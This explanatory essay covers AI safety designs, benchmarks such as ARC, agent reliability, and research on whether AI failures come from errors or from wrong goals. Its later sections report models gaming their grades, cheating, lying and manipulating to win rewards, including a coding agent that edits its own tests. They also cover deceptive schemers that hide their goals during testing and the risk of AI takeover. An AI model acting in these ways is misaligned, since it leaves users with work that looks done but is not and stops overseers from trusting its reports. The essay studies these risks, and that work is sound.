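The argument also assumes that the initial beliefs and the data are neutral, meaning that nobody has arranged them to make the posterior steer people towards harm. It further assumes that the ideal Predictor, which matches the posterior exactly, is safe behind the guardrail. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If 20 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects added up, the chance of harm would rise from 1% to about 7%, even though every answer passed the check.

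A weaker argument does not require C to be small. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the system will also be safe in that limit. The argument does not cover real Predictors, which will all stop short of the limit.

The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, from people who misuse correct answers, or from agents that developers build around the Predictor. For the harms it does cover, if the ideal Predictor is safe, a dangerous Predictor must be inaccurate. Making the Predictor more accurate would then also make it safer, which is the most attractive feature of the design.

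The Predictor could also go wrong if its neural network contains knowledge, or even a hidden planning process, that never appears in its answers. The Predictor must therefore state the intermediate claims behind its more difficult predictions, and training penalises inconsistent claims. Bengio and colleagues say that this only partly solves the problem, since some of the network's knowledge may be impossible to put into words. They argue that a hidden planner would still have to produce the coordinated errors that they expect to be rare.

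### Planning and competition

Much useful work seems to need planning. A scientist chooses experiments, looks at the results and changes course, and a system that only answers questions does none of this. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or ordinary program code can act, using the Predictor's answers to decide what to do. For example, a program could query the Predictor to find which of 1,000 experiments is most likely to distinguish between two theories, then order that experiment. The goal would be visible in the code, where people can check it.

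The reply shows that a Predictor without goals can be useful, but the complete system may again be an agent. Suppose the code uses the Predictor to estimate the probability that each of a million plans will cure cancer within a year, then carries out the plan with the highest probability. The system is maximising expected value for a fixed goal, so Russell's example of a machine that gives everyone tumours applies to it. The guardrail would have to recognise the harm, but it checks only for harms that its designers have specified. A bad goal is easier to find if people can read it, but a short objective such as "cure cancer" can seem harmless even when they do.

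Competition is another difficulty. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete tools, because a person who has to read and approve every recommendation slows a tool down, and because an agent can improve itself by choosing what to study and which computations to run. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie warn that races between developers create pressure to release systems before adequate safety testing. A company that kept its system as an adviser might lose customers to one that sold an agent.

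Bengio and colleagues' partial answer is that developers can use the Predictor to check the actions of an untrusted agent. A company could then sell agents and still benefit from a component without goals, but their theorem does not cover the safety of such combinations. They argue that the new training data lose none of the information that language models use, so in principle the Predictor could be as capable, but they have not tested this. Their design also starts from a new network instead of an existing language model, so a company would have to pay for the training before finding out. Drexler's services have less of this problem, since many buyers want one task done well and have no use for a general agent.

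### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world, and scoring it only on accuracy can reward it for doing so. Suppose a predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it says 50%, some depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails half the time. If it says 99%, nearly everyone withdraws and the bank fails 99% of the time. Each forecast matches the failure rate it produces. If the predictor's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for failure, 0 for survival), the average penalty is 0.25 for the first forecast and about 0.01 for the second. A predictor that learned from its published forecasts would therefore learn to say 99%, making the bank much more likely to fail.

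The second step of the safety argument is meant to rule this out. Each Predictor trains on a fixed set of past data, so the later success or failure of its own forecasts cannot reward it. Developers may not choose between versions based on their accuracy after release. When several forecasts would each come true if published, the inspectable code chooses among them by stated rules, and might choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. In the example, it would publish the 50% forecast. If no forecast would remain correct after release, the code can look for the one that comes closest.

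This is a good answer for a single round of training. Later versions may train on records of what happened after earlier releases, which Bengio and colleagues allow as long as the records are treated only as evidence. The rule about developers is more difficult. A company whose forecasts come true will attract customers and investment, and its methods will spread, even if no training run rewards a forecast for its effects. Bengio and colleagues also say it is hard to tell from a Predictor's answers alone whether its training followed the rule, so outsiders would need access to the training process.

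## Measuring machines by how often they succeed, from 2019

Bengio and colleagues would judge their Predictor by how closely its answers match a fixed standard. Most developers already judge AI systems in a similar but cruder way, by the percentage of test tasks a system gets right. Few would define intelligence as this percentage, but it largely determines which systems people call more capable. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected that a high percentage may show only how much a system has practised.

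### The success rate as a working definition

Benchmarks let laboratories compare their systems without agreeing on what intelligence is. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of photographs, compared with about 26% for the next-best entry. Researchers in computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years, without first having to settle whether recognising images takes intelligence.

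Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, define skill by how often a system succeeds. They rank the possible outputs for each input by how close each one brings the system to its goal. A system is skilled if it picks one of the highest-ranked outputs often enough, such as a winning chess move in 95% of positions. Even a look-up table can be skilled in this sense, so they treat skill as only a part of intelligence, which for them also requires learning, knowledge and reasoning.

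A single score for general ability also requires someone to choose the tasks and their weights, and Molina notes there is no consensus on how to do this. Suppose system A solves 90% of mathematics tasks and 50% of coding tasks, while system B solves 60% and 75%. With equal weights, A leads 70% to 67.5%. If coding counts double, B leads 70% to about 63%.

### Chollet's objection

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience. With unlimited training data, or unlimited knowledge built in by programmers, developers can produce as much skill as they like, but that skill is little evidence of how well the system copes with anything new. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, notes that his definition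 takes account of what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise.

In simplified form, the score for one task is

skill × GD / (P + E)

Here GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the experience it needed to reach that level of skill. The full measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks. If two programs win equally often at a new game with the same GD, but one needed 10 units of knowledge and experience and the other needed 1,000, the first program's score is a hundred times higher.

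Chollet measured these quantities by description length, so nobody can calculate his score, or Legg and Hutter's, exactly. His definition is most useful as a warning against treating a test score on known tasks as evidence about unknown ones. A company that wants software to read invoices need not worry that the software's skill came from built-in knowledge or extensive training data, provided that the invoices stay the same.

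### The ARC tests

Chollet built a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on this idea. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one puzzle, each row has a single grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since the rules differ between puzzles and require only basic ideas such as counting and simple geometry, memorising old solutions should help little.

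People find the puzzles fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks of the first version scored 97% and 98%. Each task in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. Machines took longer to reach high scores. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model initiative, reached 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

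The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describe it as a test of agents, which have to explore each game and infer its goal. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, each completed level earns

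(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as that player scores only 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

In March every leading model scored below 1%. The table shows later results with the organisers' standard setup and with one that keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

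| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The best models now meet the efficiency part of this definition in these games, when efficiency is measured by the number of actions.

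The count leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to include. It covers experience within the game but not the model's earlier training, which is far more than any player has had. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, it also ignores computation between moves. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In Chollet's terms, that may be a more impressive result than a higher score by a much larger model, because a smaller model trained on less data has had less opportunity to get its skill from training.

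The rapid rise in scores undermines the use of ARC as evidence that AI systems cannot learn new skills, but it doesn't refute Chollet's definition. The organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Critics can fairly complain that the test changes whenever machines succeed at it. The organisers say they are measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and such a measure has to change as the gap narrows.

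### Competence and performance

A test score records performance, meaning what a system did on one occasion under particular conditions. Competence is the underlying ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction in 1965 to separate a speaker's knowledge of a language from the slips of everyday speech. A tired speaker may say "they was" despite knowing English grammar, and someone who has memorised a phrasebook may order dinner perfectly with almost no knowledge of the grammar.

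The July result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how performance can understate competence. The standard setup threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to start its reasoning again each time. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

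Chollet accepted general settings open to every customer, but not software made for the benchmark. An earlier experiment supports him. With software hand-made for one familiar game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The programmers had put their own understanding of the first game into the software, which is what Chollet meant by buying skill.

Performance can also overstate competence. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models the 400 public training puzzles from the first version of ARC. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, the models had to use its rule in five others:

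- write a program that carries out the rule
- decide which of five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work back from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. Individual models dropped by 25 to 52 percentage points. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time.

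Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each test 90% of the time, with independent failures, passes all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore compared the results with the rate expected from independent failures. They also found that models often contradicted a rule they had just written down correctly, which arithmetic doesn't explain. A person who understood the rule would seldom do that. But the models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were older than those that now do best on ARC-AGI-3, and most ran with little time for reasoning.

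A model's success rate can also stay about the same between runs while the tasks it gets right change. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and on 188 in the next, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. About a fifth of the puzzles it passed in each run were ones it did not pass in the other, so a single run did not reliably show which puzzles the model could solve.

A model's score can differ from its competence because the model is judged by the wrong standard. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models can look irrational even when they do what their training rewarded, because evaluators measure something other than the training goal. For example, a model trained to continue text plausibly may give the usual answer to a famous puzzle even though the tester has changed a number, so that answer is now wrong.

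### How small errors compound

Unreliability matters more in long tasks, because one uncorrected mistake can spoil the whole result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, all 100 steps of a task succeed 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they all succeed 90% of the time. An improvement that hardly shows in a test of single steps therefore more than doubles the success rate on the whole task.

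The same formula gives the longest task that a system can complete at any required success rate s:

n = ln s / ln p

If a system is equally likely to make an error at each step, the task length it completes half the time is about 69 times (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99) the length it completes 99% of the time. This ratio does not depend on the system's error rate.

The formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. It then does as well as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors but never checks its work.

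### Time horizons

AI systems do not divide their work into equal steps, so the evaluation organisation METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would take. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR recorded how long people needed for software and reasoning tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating the agents' success rate to task length. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

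By May 2026 the longest horizon was about sixteen hours, according to Levine. That was 19 times the figure from a little over a year earlier, a doubling every three to four months. Sixteen hours is how long the tasks take a person, and the machine may finish much sooner. The agent fails at half of the tasks of that length.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time, so that an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. With a half-life of sixteen hours, the limits would be:

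| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 5 hours |
| 90% | about 2.4 hours |
| 99% | about 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 83 seconds |

The table shows why people can disagree about whether the same system is ready for use. A researcher who can try again after a failure may accept a 50% chance of success on two days' work, while a hospital that needs 99% reliability could leave the system unsupervised for only 15 minutes.

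The lower rows are guesses because they assume a constant failure rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was around a fifth of the 50% horizon, while a constant rate implies about a third. Agents therefore fail at short tasks more often than Ord's simple model predicts. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent can't do 2% of tasks at every length, perhaps because it misreads a certain kind of diagram, it can't reach a 99% success rate however short the tasks are.

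### Long runs without an error

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested whether errors are equally likely throughout a task. They gave language models both the plan and the information they needed, so the models only had to carry out simple steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the run went on. One cause was that models made more mistakes when their context already contained some of their own. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this effect. For models without such reasoning, long tasks are even harder than the formula implies.

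In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured whether agents gave consistent results in repeated runs, coped with small changes to a task, failed in predictable ways and kept the harm from failures small. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their results predate the strongest models of late 2026, but the distinction between capability and reliability remains useful. An agent that always fails at the same tenth of its tasks is easier to work with than one that fails at a random tenth, because its users can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

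A system can also be far more reliable than the model inside it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move makes it fail. They asked for each move separately, giving the model the method and the current position but not the history. They threw away answers that looked faulty and kept sampling until one answer had enough more votes than any other.

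Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and the system waits until one move leads by four votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about 1 in 99⁴, or 1 in 96 million. The system then completes all the moves without an error about 99% of the time. Without voting, its chance of doing so would be practically zero.

The experiment shows that a long error-free run does not require an infallible model. But the puzzle suited this approach unusually well, because the experiment's designers could state the method in advance and divide the work into tiny, separate decisions. Voting also removes only errors that vary between attempts, so it does not help when the model misunderstands a rule in the same way each time.

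### Success rates in late 2026

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46%, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

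These figures are hard to reconcile with a time horizon of sixteen hours. If the failure rate is constant, an agent with that horizon should complete a three-hour task 88% of the time. OpenAI's 46% corresponds to a horizon of under three hours, although its agents were working five months later. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a clear test of success, whereas much research work depends on unwritten knowledge about a company's code and on what a colleague wants. A time horizon therefore describes how an agent performs on a particular collection of tasks, not the length of job it can do in general.

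The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Because the standard is human work, which has faults, an agent's work can count as a success even if it contains errors.

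These percentages don't distinguish harmless failures from disastrous ones. An agent that fails at half its projects but reports its failures may waste only a little time, while one that fails at 5% and hides the problem in working software could do much more damage.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Few mathematicians could make progress on 372 research problems in a lifetime, although 9% would look poor as a test score.

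The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. This was an elementary mistake by a system that had produced hundreds of new results. It would count against the model's intelligence if intelligence means error-free performance, but would barely change an estimate based on success at difficult goals. Turing made the same allowance for mathematicians who make mistakes while trying new techniques.

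The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers (around 325) came with code that a proof checker can verify. A checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so it would reject a proof with a wrong sign in an essential step.

A model that usually fails can still produce reliable output if its work is checked. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at proofs, of which 100 are correct, and a checker accepts all the correct ones and rejects the rest. Readers see only correct proofs, even though 90% of the model's attempts were wrong.

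The quality of the checker then becomes critical. If a human reviewer wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a hundred, nine of the 900 failures get through, and about 8% of the accepted proofs are wrong. On harder problems, where only 10 attempts in 1,000 are correct, the same reviewer accepts about 10 faulty proofs, so about half of the accepted proofs are wrong. A reviewer who is good enough for easy problems may therefore be useless for hard ones, even if equally careful with both.

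Machine checking solves this problem for proofs, but few other tasks can be checked this way. If a model writes a flawless proof on its tenth attempt, a checker can identify it, but no similar checker exists for answers about whether a company should close a factory.

### Failures as accidents

Those who see danger mainly in errors treat failures as accidents, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe as unintended but potentially harmful consequences of AI. As in aviation and other engineering, the remedies are to test a system before release, limit the damage a single failure can do, and add independent checks so that one fault is not enough to cause harm. If three checks each miss one error in ten, independently of one another, together they miss one in a thousand.

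Three copies of the same model may miss the same errors, in which case the second and third checks add almost nothing. Rare failures are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 successes in a row. To show that it fails less than once in a million, they need about three million. Even one failure in a million may be too many if a failure could kill thousands of people.

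The tests also have to resemble real use. Levine describes a hypothetical AI tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. It does very well on a benchmark of short, standard problems, but its users need help with one difficult step. It even solves problems kept out of its training, because these reuse the same forms and substitutions. Testers who relied on its pass rate would expect far fewer failures than its users find.

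Better tests could correct that estimate, but Levine's tool can also fail its users without making an error. It may produce a valid formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The proof checker will accept it, and adding more checkers wouldn't help, because they check the proof against the statement the tool wrote, so someone has to read the statement and notice that it is the wrong one.

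In mathematics this may waste an afternoon. Levine's other example is a system that recommends videos or articles. Its designers want it to benefit users, but they never define "benefit" and instead measure time spent on the platform. Material that leaves people angry, anxious or addicted can then score well. If the system predicts perfectly what will hold each person's attention, it makes no mistakes by its specification. Improving its accuracy would only make it better at holding people who would be happier elsewhere. Ordinary testing would not expose the fault, because the testers would also be measuring time spent.

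## Whether AI failures are errors or the pursuit of wrong goals, from 2023

An AI system that causes harm may have made a mistake, or it may have competently pursued a goal that nobody intended. A car that brakes late because its camera misread the road needs a better camera, while a recommender that keeps people watching by making them angry needs a different goal. The argument that goal-achieving machines are dangerous is mostly about wrong goals and assumes that a very intelligent machine would pursue its goal consistently. Since 2023, researchers have tried to test that assumption.

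### The hot mess conjecture

In a blog post, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He calls an entity coherent if its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and a "hot mess" if it keeps undermining itself. His main example is people, who are apparently the most intelligent animals yet pursue conflicting goals that change over time. He also argued that acting only for one fixed goal severely constrains a system, and that this constraint should become harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex.

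To test the conjecture, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, without telling them what he expected. Four of them drew up a list of 60 entities, made up of people, other organisms, organisations and machine-learning models. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence, with one person doing two of these tasks. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and models), entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

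These results reflect the opinions of a small group with similar backgrounds, and Sohl-Dickstein called the study a pilot. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question combined several things, including whether a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermined itself. A university has many more goals than a thermostat but doesn't necessarily defeat its own purposes more often. Judges may also mistake a plan they don't understand for confusion. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but harder to understand.

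An entity can also become less coherent and more powerful at the same time. Sohl-Dickstein estimated effective capability as total capability multiplied by the share applied coherently. An entity with 10 units of capability and 90% coherence has an effective capability of 9 units, while one with 100 units and 50% coherence has 50. Humans may similarly be incoherent but still capable enough to decide what happens to gorillas.

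He thought one reason for reassurance was that an incoherent machine would show its faults throughout its development, whereas a consistent machine with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with measurements. The group, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave AI models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

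error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its answers and that average. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that answers 110 every time has a mean squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same error, but its average is correct, so all of its error is from variance.

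Statisticians usually use this division to compare copies of a model trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues kept each language model fixed and varied only the random choices it made while answering and, for exam questions, the worked examples in its prompt. They then added up the results over all the questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average. The score describes the composition of the mistakes, not their number.

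### What the measure does on pass-or-fail tasks

For software tasks, Hägele and colleagues gave the model 1 for each test its code passed and 0 for each test it failed. If a model passes a test with probability p, its average score is p, which is 1 − p short of the target. Then:

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single test, the measure is therefore just the success rate. The table applies the formulas to three imaginary models.

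| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Always fails the same fifth of the tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes every test 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |

The first two models fail equally often but have very different error-incoherence scores. The third makes a quarter as many errors as the first but has a higher score, so a rising score can be a sign of improvement.

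Error-incoherence here is the probability that a model succeeds on a new attempt if someone picks one of its failures at random and lets it try that test again. This helps a user decide whether to retry a task or look for a different model, but it gives little indication of whether the model has anything like a goal.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as its attitude to being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers to each question because their estimates became stable at about that number.

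In all these settings, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because this could be explained by harder questions needing more reasoning and also leading to more slips, Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were clearly less consistent, though about as accurate.

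If every software test had the same pass rate, error-incoherence would equal that rate, so it would fall as tasks became harder. In the results, it rose with task length, even though the models generally failed more tests on longer tasks. A failure on a longer task was therefore more likely to disappear if the model tried again.

In one example, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it isn't typical.

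### Larger models, a synthetic optimiser and averaging

The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower bias and lower variance. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues called this trend noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

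They also tested networks on a task whose correct goal they knew exactly. They trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl-shaped function. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of thousands of starting points. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

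If this also holds for large AI systems, they will tend to acquire the right goal before they become reliable at pursuing it. But the networks in this experiment learned from a teacher that always headed for the right place, so the experiment doesn't show what a network learns when its teacher sometimes rewards the wrong thing.

Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent because it reduces variance but not bias. Suppose an error of 0.20 consists of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance. Averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.04, so the total error is 0.08 and error-incoherence is 0.5. With 16 attempts, the variance is 0.01, the total error is 0.05 and error-incoherence is 0.2. Hägele and colleagues found the expected fall in variance when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. Larger reasoning budgets also made errors slightly more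 consistent for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more chances to correct themselves.

An agent acting in the world often has no such opportunity. It can't send an email 16 times and take the average.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

Hägele and colleagues inferred that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In a blog post, they imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

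Their conclusion has an important exception for badly specified training targets. Bias in a model's behaviour can come from missing the target or from the target itself being wrong. They believed their own tasks had accurate targets, but where developers specify a target badly, they expected the wrong target to become the main source of error as models improve.

Training can reduce a model's error while making nearly all of the remaining error consistent. Suppose people want the answer 100 but accidentally train a model to give 110. An early version averages 125 with a variance of 400, so its error is 25² + 400 = 1,025, and its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is about 0.39. A later version averages 110 with a variance of 4, so its error is 10² + 4 = 104 and its error-incoherence is about 0.04.

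The results therefore concern the fear that a model trained towards a good goal will come to pursue a different one. They don't contradict Russell's separate warnings about machines that faithfully pursue badly chosen objectives.

### Objections to the measure

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with whether a machine will pursue a dangerous goal. In its example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error comes from inconsistency, but the error is so small that the model could still pursue almost any goal effectively. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer, by contrast, gets a perfect score for consistency.

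The post also disputes the claim that larger models are often less coherent, and the results partly support this criticism. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, and the opposite trend on hard questions was weak. Hägele and colleagues' own blog post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", but the later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence", which avoids suggesting that the experiments measured every kind of incoherence.

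Another complaint in the post is that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning models that hide their goals. A schemer would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which counts as bias, but only once it stopped hiding. During testing it might give good answers apart from a few random slips, and its error-incoherence would then be high.

The finding about reasoning length, the strongest in the paper, may also have another explanation. Suppose a question has one answer with a two-line justification and three others that each need a page of argument to look plausible. Short attempts will nearly all give the first answer, and long attempts will be spread over the other three. The question then causes the inconsistency, and longer thinking has not made the model less coherent. Splitting the answers to each question by length does not rule this out.

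Another problem is that variance combines failures with different causes. A model may read an instruction and lose track of it hours later, or it may never look for information that was easily available. It may also have the relevant facts but give them too little weight. These failures need different remedies, and experiments could distinguish them. If repeating the instruction just before a decision fixes the behaviour, the model had probably lost track of it. If giving the model a chance to ask a question helps, it was probably missing information.

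### Models that learn to game their grades

The opposing worry is that training makes models consistently pursue the wrong goals. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents November 2026 lectures by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback. He argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

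Measuring an AI's error against the grade it receives can't detect whether it is pursuing the grade instead of what its users want. For example, a coding agent might discover that it can edit the tests that check its work, and so pass them all on every attempt. Its measured error would be zero. But every attempt would fail to do what its users wanted, and measured against that goal, its error would be all bias.

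Christiano's worry is compatible with most of what Hägele and colleagues found, because a grade that differs from what developers want is a badly specified target. In their blog post, they even recommend worrying relatively more about models that exploit their rewards. Christiano and Hägele's group differ more about how bad things could get. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano sees a high risk that AI will take over within three years. His case depends on models staying consistent enough to carry out a plan, whereas Hägele and colleagues expect failures at such tasks to be erratic. But the models they studied date from 2025, and agents can now complete much longer tasks.

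### Measuring goal-directedness and preferences

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a more direct way to measure goals. They score a system by how much better one can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. Their method compares the best prediction based on that goal, allowing for some random mistakes, with a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

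Suppose a mouse chooses between two doors and there is cheese behind one of them. If it always goes to the cheese, the assumption that it wants cheese predicts each choice perfectly, and the score is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit per choice. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

A mouse that finds the cheese half the time scores 0. Unlike error-incoherence, this score rises as the mouse becomes more reliable. But a high score for one goal does not rule out other goals. If the door with the cheese is also the warmer one, assuming that the mouse wants warmth predicts its choices equally well.

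In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues tested whether language models use all of their abilities when given a goal. They measured how well each model did parts of a task, such as estimating the heights of blocks, and used the results to calculate how well it should do the whole task, such as building a tall tower. If random choices would earn 20 points and a model has the skills to earn 80 but earns 50, it has achieved half of the improvement that its abilities allow. Most models fell short of their abilities, and a model's shortfall was fairly similar from task to task. This suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal is partly separate from how good it is at the steps.

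In research on preferences, by contrast, larger language models appear more coherent. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers, using a statistical model derived from Thurstone's work. The choices of larger models fitted a single utility function better and contained fewer cycles like the one that cost the trader with the paintings her money. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing, such as those that were higher for lives in some countries than in others.

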